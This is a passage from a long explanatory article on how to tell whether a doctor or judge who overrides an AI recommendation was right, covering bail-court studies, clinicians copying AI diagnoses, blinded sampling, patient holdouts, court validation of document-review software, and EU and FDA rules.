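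## Evidence that a departure from the AI was right

Even a trial as large as MASAI cannot show whether a radiologist was right to overrule the AI in a particular woman's case. A doctor needs evidence about the individual case when a patient sues over a departure from the AI. Developers need it too, because a departure that turns out to be right could serve as a label for training the next model.

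It is hard to judge whether a departure from the AI was right because people see only the outcome of the action taken. If a doctor gives a drug against the AI's advice and the patient dies, the record will contain the death but not what would have happened without the drug.

### How overriding can look harmful when it helps

Suppose a hospital's AI gives advice in 10,000 cases. Doctors follow it in 9,500, and 380 of those (4%) end badly. They override it in the other 500, and 50 of those (10%) end badly. A manager who compares the two rates may conclude that overriding is dangerous and tell the doctors to stop.

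But doctors do not override at random. They tend to do it when something about the patient worries them, so those 500 patients were probably sicker to begin with. The useful comparison is with the same 500 patients if the doctors had followed the AI. The hospital's records are equally consistent with all three rows of this table:

| Bad outcomes in the 500 cases if doctors had followed the AI | Bad outcomes that occurred | Effect of overriding |
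|---|---|---|
| 4% (20) | 50 | Caused 30 |
| 10% (50) | 50 | None |
| 16% (80) | 50 | Prevented 30 |

The figure in the first column can come only from comparable cases in which doctors followed the AI. Those cases must resemble the 500 in whatever prompted the doctors to override, but the record often leaves this out. The patient may have looked grey, for example, or a relative may have mentioned a fall. A hospital that matches patients only on recorded facts will tend to choose healthier ones for comparison, so overriding will still look worse than it is.

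Random assignment allows a fair comparison between overriding the AI and always following it. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 10,000 patients to each of two teams. One team overrides the AI in 500 cases and has 430 bad outcomes overall, while the other always follows it and has 460. The difference of 30 estimates how many bad outcomes overriding prevented, though nobody can tell which patients benefited. A difference that small could easily be luck, and the hospital would need about 74,000 patients per team to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing only the disputed cases would take about 490 per team, but the team that always follows the AI does not know which of its patients the other team would have treated differently.

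Overriding the AI might have prevented some of the 380 bad outcomes among patients whose doctors followed it, but finding out also requires comparable cases in which someone did override it. If doctors stop overriding the AI, no such cases will exist, as with the cancer drug in the 2019 article.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

The best evidence on overrides comes from American bail courts, where chance often determines which judge hears a case. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have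 jailed.

Defendants released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released on its advice. Like the comparison between 10% and 4% in the hospital, this is misleading because the algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen the 80%.

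Whether a judge was right to depart from the algorithm depends on how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody observed. Judges received similar mixes of defendants, so the misconduct rate for a judge who released everyone would have been about the same as the rate for the whole population. No judge released everyone, but some came close. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to a 100% release rate, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk-score cutoff to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at each release rate.

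On average, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. According to the published averages, the judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. This implies that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct if released. The 9% is rough, because an error of one point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

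The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, in cases that looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

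This method depends on random assignment and differences among judges. Without random assignment, the same data would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Even with it, the estimates were generally too imprecise to evaluate individual judges, who averaged about 610 cases and 110 overrides each. The law also gives bail judges a single goal that a court can measure, which doctors rarely have.

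### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the trial design from the previous section to a pretrial risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports interim results from 1,891 cases in which the score's recommendation was randomly either shown to the judge or withheld. The judge could require cash bail or release the person without a deposit.

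The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see it and in 24.5% when the judge did, which implies a copy rate of about 19%. The effect is clearer among people for whom the score recommended cash bail. The judge released 57% of them without a deposit when the recommendation was hidden (195 of 344) and 48% when it was visible (162 of 335).

Seeing the AI's recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge imposed unnecessary bail or released people who then committed misconduct. These mistakes should have become less common if the judge had been good at choosing which recommendations to ignore. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge did not necessarily override the right recommendations. This fits the wider literature, in which AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, according to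 *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026).

The score alone would have done worse than the judge, as would Llama 3, a language model given the same facts. This is compatible with the finding that an algorithm beat 90% of judges, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin analysis used the score's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. The score recommended cash bail for more than a third of arrestees, while the judge, working without it, required bail for a quarter. The same score might have compared better with a more lenient cutoff.

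Whether a departure was right also depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge over the score if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a release followed by a missed date. For new violent crimes, the threshold is 0.35. Below those thresholds the results are ambiguous, and the data did not favour the score at any weighting Ben-Michael and colleagues tried. The interim data cover only about 40% of the trial's cases, so the final results may differ.

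### Clinical disagreements and who settles them

Few clinical studies include comparisons like these. Most rely on experts to judge the disagreements between doctor and AI, so the result depends on who the experts were and whether they knew the AI's answer.

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied an online urgent-care clinic run by the Cedars-Sinai health system. The medical reference service epocrates reports that AI and physician agreed in 262 visits (56.8%), which implies a total of 461. The reviewers rated the AI's recommendation higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician's higher in 11.3%. If they gave equal ratings whenever the two agreed, they rated the physician's recommendation higher in about 52 of the 199 disagreements, rated the AI's higher in about 96, and gave equal ratings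 in the rest.

That would make about a quarter of departures improvements, but the figure has several weaknesses. The physicians who judged the disagreements knew which recommendations came from the AI, according to HCPLive (2025). ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* adds that the study included only cases in which the AI was confident, and that nearly 60% of disagreements needed a third expert to settle them. Caroline Goldzweig, a senior author, says in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care in Virtual Urgent Care* that the study's major uncertainty is how often physicians had looked at the AI's advice. The decision of a physician who never saw the advice is an independent label, but it doesn't show how well doctors override the AI.

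*Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (2026) reports a field test of AI screening for mouth cancer in which the experts who settled 112 disputed lesions had also seen the AI's output. The paper acknowledges the risk of incorporation bias. The experts found four high-risk lesions that the AI had missed, so they did not simply defer to it, but nobody knows how many more they would have found without seeing its output.

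Sometimes a disagreement between a clinician and the AI is never settled. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026) describes 102,059 online primary-care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time and chose something else in the remaining visits, about 16,000. The review notes that the clinician's choice was not an independent reference standard, so we can't tell from those visits whether the clinician or the AI was right.

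The problem also works against the AI. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* (2025) compared ChatGPT's advice for 101 patients with the decisions of a tumour board, a panel of specialists who plan cancer treatment. ChatGPT disagreed with the board in 24% of cases. Each disagreement counted against ChatGPT because the board's decision was the reference standard. Every patient received the treatment the board chose.

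Hiding the source of each recommendation removes some of the bias, because reviewers can't favour their own profession or the machine. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (2026), ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For each visit they saw diagnoses and orders from one of two models or from the clinicians who had treated the patient, without knowing which. However, their verdict is still an opinion about what should have happened, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the profession would score well.

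Another design, used in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), generates an AI suggestion for every consultation but shows it to only one group of physicians. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a different first diagnosis in 43% of consultations, compared with 60% for physicians who could not. The difference may be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if physicians were copying the AI.

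### How often clinicians abandon a correct departure

Disagreements about diagnosis are easier to settle than disagreements about treatment, because whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on what the doctor decides. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports 1,300 readings of ear images by clinicians who gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 readings. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and 96% of those final answers were correct, compared with 32% in the 104 readings where they rejected it.

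Otology professors were right in 42% of their rejections of the AI and senior residents in 47%. The rate for junior residents, calculated from the remaining figures, was only 17% (8 of 48).

Clinicians also gave up some correct departures from the AI. In 13 of the 499 disagreements, their first diagnosis was correct and their final one was wrong. They kept a correct first diagnosis in at most 33 others, so they gave up a correct diagnosis in at least 28% of the cases where they had been right and the AI wrong. A court or developer that had only the final answers would see those 13 cases as agreement and miss the evidence that the AI had erred.

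### What a doctor who departed must show in court

American courts compare a defendant with a reasonable physician who has the same knowledge and skills in similar circumstances, as Sullivan and Schweikart (2019) explain in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?* A doctor who overrode the AI therefore has to answer the claim that no reasonable doctor would have made that decision, but does not have to prove that it was right.

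A doctor may find it difficult in practice to show that departing from the AI was right. Froomkin and colleagues call overriding the machine "a terrible malpractice risk" if the machine has a significantly better chance of success on its own. The patient's lawyer can point to the AI's record over thousands of cases, and the doctor has to explain why this patient was different.

The missing comparison can also distort arguments about causation. Civil courts generally ask whether the injury would more likely than not have been avoided. In the hospital example, a lawyer could cite the 10% of bad outcomes after overrides and the 4% elsewhere, and argue that overriding caused six in ten of the bad outcomes that followed it, which would be enough to satisfy the test. If the true rate of bad outcomes in comparable cases where doctors followed the AI is 16%, overriding prevented bad outcomes, but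 the doctor can show this only if somebody has studied such cases. The patient has the burden of proof, so missing evidence should in principle weaken the patient's case. But a misleading statistic can take the place of that evidence, and the doctor then needs evidence to rebut it.

Courts rely on expert witnesses to establish what a reasonable doctor would do. According to Sullivan and Schweikart, these experts may draw on the clinical literature, statements by the Food and Drug Administration, medical societies' guidelines and research findings. They add that the profession's custom largely decides the matter. All of these sources could come to depend on the AI:

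- Experts may have trained and practised with the AI's answers in view.
- Studies may have scored doctors against contaminated labels, and guidelines may rely on those studies.
- Custom may simply be to follow the AI.

In the first section's example, the better clinician had an apparent sensitivity of 49% when measured against contaminated labels, and the AI had 89%. An expert who relied on a study like that would testify in good faith that the defendant's judgment was worse than the AI's. More experts would not help if they had all read the same literature. An expert could still help the defendant by reading the original scan without knowing the AI's answer or what happened to the patient, if the expert had learned to read scans without AI.

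Jurors may also distrust some departures more than others. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), lay participants imagined receiving the result of a lung scan. The radiologist's recommendation was followed by 63% of participants when no AI was involved, 64.5% when the radiologist was more concerned than the AI, and 47.9% when the radiologist was less concerned. The participants were choosing their own care, not deciding a lawsuit, but a jury may react similarly to a doctor who dismissed an AI's warning.

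Research on bail suggests that people respond to the prospect of blame. Alex Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a lenient algorithmic recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. She thinks the recommendation may reduce judges' liability for mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they faced re-election. Misconduct barely changed, so following the recommendations more often protected the judges more than the public. If doctors respond to lawsuits in the same way, they will depart from AI recommendations less often, leaving fewer cases from which to learn whether departures work.

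### Hard to prove and impossible to prove

A departure from the AI can still be proved justified, sometimes by a single later event and sometimes only by comparing many patients.

| AI's advice | What the doctor did | What could show that the doctor was right | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer | Ordered a biopsy | The biopsy finds cancer | Whether early treatment changed the outcome |
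| Possible cancer | Waited | Years pass without cancer | Whether a slow-growing tumour is present |
| Stop life support | Continued | The patient recovers | Little that matters to the decision |
| Use drug A | Used drug B | Nothing in this patient's record | Whether drug A would have worked better |

An autopsy can settle a dispute about diagnosis after a patient dies. If a doctor treated a blood clot that the AI had ruled out, and the pathologist finds the clot, the doctor was right about the disease and the AI was wrong. The finding is largely independent of both because the pathologist examines tissue that neither of them saw. But hospitals perform autopsies after only a minority of deaths, and a pathologist who has read the AI's diagnosis in the notes may look harder for that disease than for others. An autopsy also cannot show whether a different treatment would have saved the patient.

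Second tests can be done on living patients, so they reach more people than autopsies do. A better scan, an operation or a laboratory result can show that the doctor was right, as cone-beam scans did for the teeth that the dental AI missed. But the doctor has to order the test, and insurers may not want to pay for one that the AI rates as unnecessary.

What happens to a patient afterwards is most useful as evidence when the doctor did less than the AI advised, although the lay participants trusted this kind of departure least. In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (2026), emergency physicians reviewed the advice of decision-support software on a nurse phone line (the software is not described as AI). They agreed with it in 56% of 15,196 calls, lowered the urgency in 34% and raised it in 10%. If a caller whom the software would have sent to hospital stays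 at home and recovers, the physician's decision was safe. If a caller goes to hospital against the software's advice and recovers, they might also have recovered at home, unless the hospital found something that needed treatment.

When a doctor rejects the treatment an AI recommends, proof that the doctor was right has to come from groups of similar patients. A doctor's own record will seldom be enough, since even 110 overrides per bail judge were too few to grade most judges. The doctor's best evidence may be a note, written at the time, of something the AI did not know. The bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used such information. An expert can assess whether the doctor's reason was sound even if nobody can tell how the other treatment would have turned out.

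Comparing groups becomes impractical as departures become rare. In the hospital example, a study would need about 490 overridden cases and as many comparable ones in which doctors followed the AI. A hospital with 10,000 cases a year would collect enough overridden cases in about a year if doctors overrode the AI 5% of the time. At 0.5%, this would take ten years, during which the developer would probably have replaced the AI several times.

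## Ways to keep an independent reference, and what they cost

When overrides are that rare, a hospital that wants evidence about its AI has to collect it deliberately. It may need new labels for training, a baseline of human performance without the AI, or a way to tell whether overrides were right.

The method also depends on how the AI has affected the records. If clinicians copy its diagnoses, the hospital needs some readers who cannot see its answers, but every patient can still benefit from the AI. If its warnings change what happens to patients, the hospital can learn what would have happened without them only from patients whose doctors saw no warning.

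| Method | New training labels | Baseline without AI | Evidence about departures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a random sample without the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a better test settles disagreements | Many readings when disease is rare |
| Record the doctor's answer before showing the AI's | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | A doctor must read every case |
| Leave some patients without the AI (a holdout) | Yes | Yes | Only for groups | Those patients lose the AI's help |
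| Record whether AI output was in view | Sorts labels but adds none | No | Partly | Small |
| Add new human data to each training set | Yes | No | No | A steady supply of human work |
| Run a second AI | No | No | Finds disputes but cannot settle them | A second system and its data |
| Fund a corps of experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Salaries and training |
| Require a doctor's involvement | Only if the doctor answers first | Only if the doctor answers first | Only if the doctor answers first | Little or no saving on doctors |

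### Reading a random sample without the AI

A hospital can pick cases at random and have a clinician read them without the AI's output, while the patient's own doctor uses the AI as usual. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this kind of check for AI judges. Clinicians would review a random sample of the cases the judge passed, and some cases on which the judge and a clinician agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Agreement rates alone can be misleading. In their hypothetical example, two judges each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes, but one misses all five unsafe notes and the other catches all five.

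The cost depends mainly on how rare the disease is. Suppose an AI's sensitivity is about 90%, and a hospital wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives the number of people with the disease that the sample must contain:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139

If 10% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 1,390 readings. If 0.6% have it, roughly the rate at which breast screening finds cancer, it needs about 23,000. Estimating sensitivity to within 2 points at that rate would take about 144,000, and a separate estimate for each of five age groups would multiply either figure by five.

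One person would need about 390 hours to do 23,000 readings at a minute per image, and about 1,200 hours, or most of a working year, at the 190 seconds that the veterinary radiologists took per X-ray. Sampling only the patients whom the AI cleared saves few readings. If the AI's specificity is 95% and biopsies have already confirmed or ruled out cancer in the flagged patients, the hospital still needs about 19,600 readings, because missed cancers are rare among the cleared patients.

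The readings alone also cannot serve as the truth. A clinician with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find 125 of the 139 cancers and raise about 1,150 false alarms. Judged against those labels, an AI with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would appear to have a sensitivity of 13%. Somebody has to re-examine the suspicious cases with a better test, or wait for later diagnoses, as the MASAI researchers did with their control arm of nearly 53,000 women.

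Doctors could also record an answer before they see the AI's. In the dog X-ray experiment this took no extra time, and it produced an independent label for every case along with a record of who changed their mind. But it requires a doctor to read every case, so the hospital gives up the savings it bought the AI for. The hospital could instead apply the rule to a random tenth of cases, which would yield 23,000 independent readings from 230,000 patients.

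### A blind sample ordered by a court

Lawyers have faced a similar problem in large lawsuits, where each side must hand over the documents the other has properly requested. A company may hold millions of documents. In technology-assisted review, software learns from lawyers' decisions which documents are likely to be relevant, and the lawyers leave many of the rest unread. The other side must then trust that the software did not miss anything important.

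In January 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered the parties in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) to test software-assisted document review with a blind sample. The order was signed by Maura Grossman, the special master (an expert whom the court had appointed to supervise part of the case). A party that used the software had to draw 3,000 documents at random: 500 that the review had found relevant, 500 that a person had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that nobody had read because of the software. It then had to mix them and give them to a lawyer who knew the case but could not see where each document came from or how anyone had marked it.

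The party used that lawyer's answers to estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review had found. The following figures are invented:

| Group of documents | Size | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by a person | 100,000 | 25 of 500 | 5,000 |
| Left unread | 800,000 | 50 of 2,000 | 20,000 |

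The review found 90,000 of an estimated 115,000 relevant documents, a recall of 78%. Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the importance of the missed documents also counts. The party had to give its opponent and the special master all 3,000 decisions and a copy of every relevant document it had missed, except those it was entitled to keep confidential.

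The order applied the same test to reviews done entirely by people. According to Bauer (2018), courts had made little effort to measure lawyers' accuracy before the use of software raised the question. eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends that Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022) reports a later dispute in which Grossman, the plaintiffs' expert, called the defendants' recall estimates "overly rosy" because the defendants had not used blind samples. She also noted that qualified reviewers working independently disagree about 30% of the time.

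A federal court in Virginia adopted a very similar protocol in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), but this is not a general rule. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite a 2024 order that required parties to disclose recall but declined to set a target. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.) Weiner and Backhouse (2019) note that lawyers dispute whether a party has to disclose its validation documents.

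The sample costs little compared with the full review. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a case in which handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. At that rate 3,000 documents would cost about $7,400, though a senior lawyer would charge more. A sample this small is enough because relevant documents are fairly common and the court accepted a looser standard than a cancer programme could. Hospitals keep their images and could have experts reread them in the same way, but they have no opponent with the right to see the results, so a regulator or insurer would have to take on that role.

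### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter published a way to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect raters when no better test exists to settle their disagreements. Both raters judge every patient in two groups, and the disease must be more common in one group than the other.

In each group, the researcher counts the patients called diseased by both raters, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so each group gives three independent numbers, and two groups give six. That is enough to solve for the six unknowns (each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence of the disease in each group), provided the raters do better than chance. The prevalence must differ between the groups, because otherwise the second group would add no new information.

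The method assumes that each rater's accuracy is the same in both groups and that the raters' errors are unrelated. Copying breaks the second assumption. The table shows what the method would find for the AI and clinician in the first section's example, with unlimited data and any two prevalences.

| Copy rate | AI's estimated sensitivity / specificity | Estimated sensitivity of the clinician's labels | True sensitivity of those labels |
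|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% / 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 85% / 93% | 93% | 88% |
| 70% | 94% / 97% | 98% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% | 80% |

The AI's true figures are 80% and 90% throughout. As copying increases, the labels get worse, but the method's estimates for both the labels and the AI go up. Adding a third group of patients would not expose the error if clinicians copy at the same rate in every group, because the wrong solution would fit all three groups perfectly. A third group normally allows a check on the assumptions because it adds three numbers and only one unknown.

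A small amount of copying does little harm. At 5% copying, the rate for readers who answered before seeing the AI's results, the method estimates the AI's sensitivity at 81%. The method is also more trustworthy when the second rater uses different information, such as a blood test, because two readers of the same scan can make the same errors without any copying.

### How many patients to hold out

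None of these methods can recover what would have happened to a patient without the AI's warning, so some patients have to go without its prediction. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many, using a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so the resulting records understate these women's risk without treatment.

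In their proposal, nobody calculates a score for women in the holdout, and doctors treat them as they would have done without one. Developers then fit the next version of the score to those women alone. If there are *N* women and *n* of them are in the holdout, the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases is

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

where *k*₁ is the rate without a score and *k*₂(*n*) is the rate with a score trained on *n* women. If the holdout is too small, the score will be poor for everyone else. If it is too large, too many women go without a useful score.

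For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the estimated best holdout size was 10,271 women, or 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with an expected total of 8,172 cases. A second estimation method gave 13,313 women and almost the same total, so the exact size matters little. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise making the holdout slightly too large if in doubt, because the total can rise faster when it is too small.

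Their figures, which include two slightly different values for *k*₁, imply that between 17 and 32 more women in the holdout would develop pre-eclampsia than if they had received the new score, an added risk of between 1 in 620 and 1 in 320 for each woman. Over the whole population, there would be 630 to 1,230 fewer cases than if nobody had a score. These numbers are illustrative, since Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original patient data and simulated the effect of training size on synthetic records.

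Under this scheme, small hospitals must hold out a larger share of their patients. If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of training cases, the best holdout size grows only with the square root of the population. By that rule, a health system with 4,000 pregnancies would need to hold out about 1,030 women, roughly a quarter of the total.

Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace a holdout group, according to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, because doctors who see a low score are more likely to leave the patient untreated. Doctors may also learn which factors affect the score and apply that knowledge to women in the holdout. Giving the two groups different doctors would reduce this effect, but doctors who have come to rely on an AI may not perform as they did before they used it.

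### Whether those patients can fairly go without

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without a holdout is often unethical because it makes the score less accurate for everybody. They acknowledge that the argument fails wherever it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. An average benefit across the population also does not explain why the particular women in the holdout should bear the risk.

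In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue that equipoise, the uncertainty that justifies a trial, usually cannot justify treating a hold-out set of patients without the model's risk score. If the score has proved useful, there is no uncertainty, and if it has not, there is little reason to use it. Equipoise might exist only when a hospital first introduces the score.

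Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a score trained on them would be less accurate for everyone else. A random draw without consent gives the best data. Drawing whole hospitals or districts at random gives neighbours the same care, but care then differs between areas. Chislett and colleagues warn that holding people out without their consent could damage trust in the health service.

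They compare two scores. SPARRA predicts a Scottish patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year, and a family doctor weighs it among many other factors. They consider a holdout defensible there, because the harm from a missing score would probably be small and slow to appear. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for a condition that can kill quickly. They argue that withholding its alerts would grossly violate research ethics even if patients consented, since they are too ill to choose freely.

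This leaves a gap where accuracy matters most because, as Chislett and colleagues point out, the more a patient stands to lose without a score, the more everybody loses when the score becomes inaccurate. A hospital's best opportunity to establish an independent reference is therefore before it switches an AI on for everyone. A randomised introduction is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the AI helps, and it records how staff perform before they get used to the AI. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise urge developers to plan, before anyone uses a score, how they will update it.

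The ethical problem is much smaller where clinicians copy the AI's diagnoses, because a clinician can read a scan without the AI, record an answer, and then look at the AI's result before the patient goes home.

### Recording where labels come from

Provenance records are the cheapest measure. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping the original ratings and recording each label's source, the rater's qualifications, whether the rater was blinded, and how the team settled disagreements. They treat a vendor's update to an underlying model as a new version even if the product's name stays the same, so the record needs the model version too. A hospital's software already has the times when it displayed an AI's answer and when the doctor entered a diagnosis, and storing both would separate many contaminated labels from independent ones.

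This sorts existing labels but doesn't create new ones, and it misses AI that people use elsewhere, as the crowd workers did. The independent labels that remain may not be typical. A scan read without the AI because the system was down is probably close to a random case, but one for which the radiologist switched the AI off because the scan looked strange is not.

Developers can use provenance records to guarantee a share of new human data in each training set. In the experiments by He and colleagues, a 25% share undid much, but not all, of the damage. A share that size would add little work for routine reports. If AI drafts cut reporting time by 15%, as in the hospital network that compared X-ray reports, writing a quarter of reports without them would add about 4% to total reporting time. Someone still has to check the human reports, because independent reports can be wrong.

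### The remedies proposed in 2019

Froomkin and colleagues considered a control group that would never receive AI care and thought it probably unworkable, because its members would receive worse treatment and nobody could say how large the group should be or how long the experiment should run. The work on holdouts partly resolves the problem of size, since only a small share of a large population needs to be held out. It does not resolve how long to run the experiment, because each update needs a fresh holdout.

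They also considered dividing patients between a "red team" and a "blue team", with a separate database and AI for each, which would periodically exchange what they had learned. They thought this was a poor solution because each AI would learn from less data, and everyone might get worse care.

Froomkin and colleagues preferred giving several AIs the same data but different designs, much as weather forecasters combine models to predict a hurricane's path. But a single company may come to dominate, because such systems are expensive to develop and cheap to run. Companies also guard their data, and Froomkin and colleagues suggest that the law might have to force them to license it. Courts would then have to decide whether consulting one AI is enough, and who is liable when two disagree.

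Later evidence supports a limited version of this idea. A second AI helped find the labelling errors in MedCalc-Bench, but physicians still had to resolve them. AI judges can also share errors, and training them on the same contaminated labels would make this more likely.

Another proposal was to tax medical AI to pay for a corps of expert radiologists, based at the National Institutes of Health or spread among teaching hospitals. The radiologists would monitor the AI's accuracy, produce new training data, do research and respond to emergencies. Froomkin and colleagues worried about how to set the size of the corps and how to train people in both medicine and machine learning.

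Based on the sampling calculation, the corps might be small. If it checked 20 products a year, with two people each reading 23,000 images per product, it would need between 9 and 29 full-time readers, assuming one minute to 190 seconds per image and 1,700 working hours a year. This excludes the time to settle disagreements and any separate checks for subgroups. Even several times that number of readers would cost far less than preserving a whole specialty, but they would need some other way to learn how their patients fared.

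Froomkin and colleagues prefer to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor, which would keep the ordinary test of reasonableness. They also considered a narrower rule that would protect doctors who overrule the AI unless they were grossly negligent, but leave them liable for failing to overrule it when they should. They feared it would encourage too many overrides. They admit that keeping doctors involved will be expensive and could leave patients without access to some care.

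They leave the courts to decide what "meaningful" requires, and the reader experiments suggest that it matters a great deal whether doctors record an opinion before or after seeing the AI's output. If courts counted a review as meaningful only when the doctor had recorded an opinion first, the rule would also preserve independent judgments for use as ground truth.

### What the rules require

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Makers of these systems must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article does not require a holdout or a blinded sample.

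On a plain reading, it may not cover most medical AI. Davis and colleagues wrote in 2022 that healthcare still relied mainly on static models that need periodic updating. Such a model does not learn while in use, even if its maker later retrains it on records it has influenced. The wording also seems to leave out cases where one company's AI contaminates the labels another company buys.

van Kolfschooten (2023), in *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, found a related weakness when she analysed the Act as first proposed, together with the EU's medical device rules. She concluded that they address bias in data and models but not bias that arises from the setting in which people use a device. Copying arises in use, though it ends up in the data.

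The article does not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advised against incorporation bias since at least 2007. In its guidance on diagnostic tests from that year, it tells makers not to compare a new test with a standard that uses the new test's own result, and to report agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity when no reference standard exists. Following this advice would keep a maker from presenting a score against copied labels as proof of accuracy, but only if the maker knew the labels were copied.

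In December 2024, the FDA finalized guidance that lets makers plan updates to AI devices in advance. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had warned about an earlier version of this approach, because a maker who can update a device without asking the FDA again might introduce a feedback loop that nobody detects. A plan that required a blinded test set for every update would address this risk.

### Who would pay

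Froomkin and colleagues describe doctors' skill as a side benefit of ordinary practice. A radiologist who reads scans all day becomes able to produce good training data at no extra cost. When an AI takes over the reading, the hospital saves a salary, but whoever needs labels later bears the loss.

A hospital that paid for 23,000 blinded readings would be in a similar position, because everyone else using the same AI would benefit from the result. Davis and colleagues add that small hospitals may lack the patients and analysts for reliable monitoring, and suggest that hospitals pool their data. They also note that licences for commercial models may forbid local updating, so a hospital could pay to find a fault it isn't allowed to fix.

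For common conditions the vendor could afford to pay, but a vendor that runs its own test has an interest in the result. Abou Mrad and colleagues want independent assessors and a sealed set of cases, and warn that the set stops being independent once its results guide revisions. The document-review order offers a workable arrangement in which the party being checked does the work and someone with opposing interests sees the results.

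Froomkin and colleagues observe that a tax on AI would raise costs for patients and might discourage hospitals from using a system that gives better diagnoses. A subsidy from general revenue would hurt patients less directly. Public money makes most sense for rare diseases. For a disease that affects one person in 100,000, finding 139 cases by random sampling would take almost 14 million readings. An archive of confirmed cases from many hospitals would be far cheaper, but would contain only patients whose disease somebody had already recognised.
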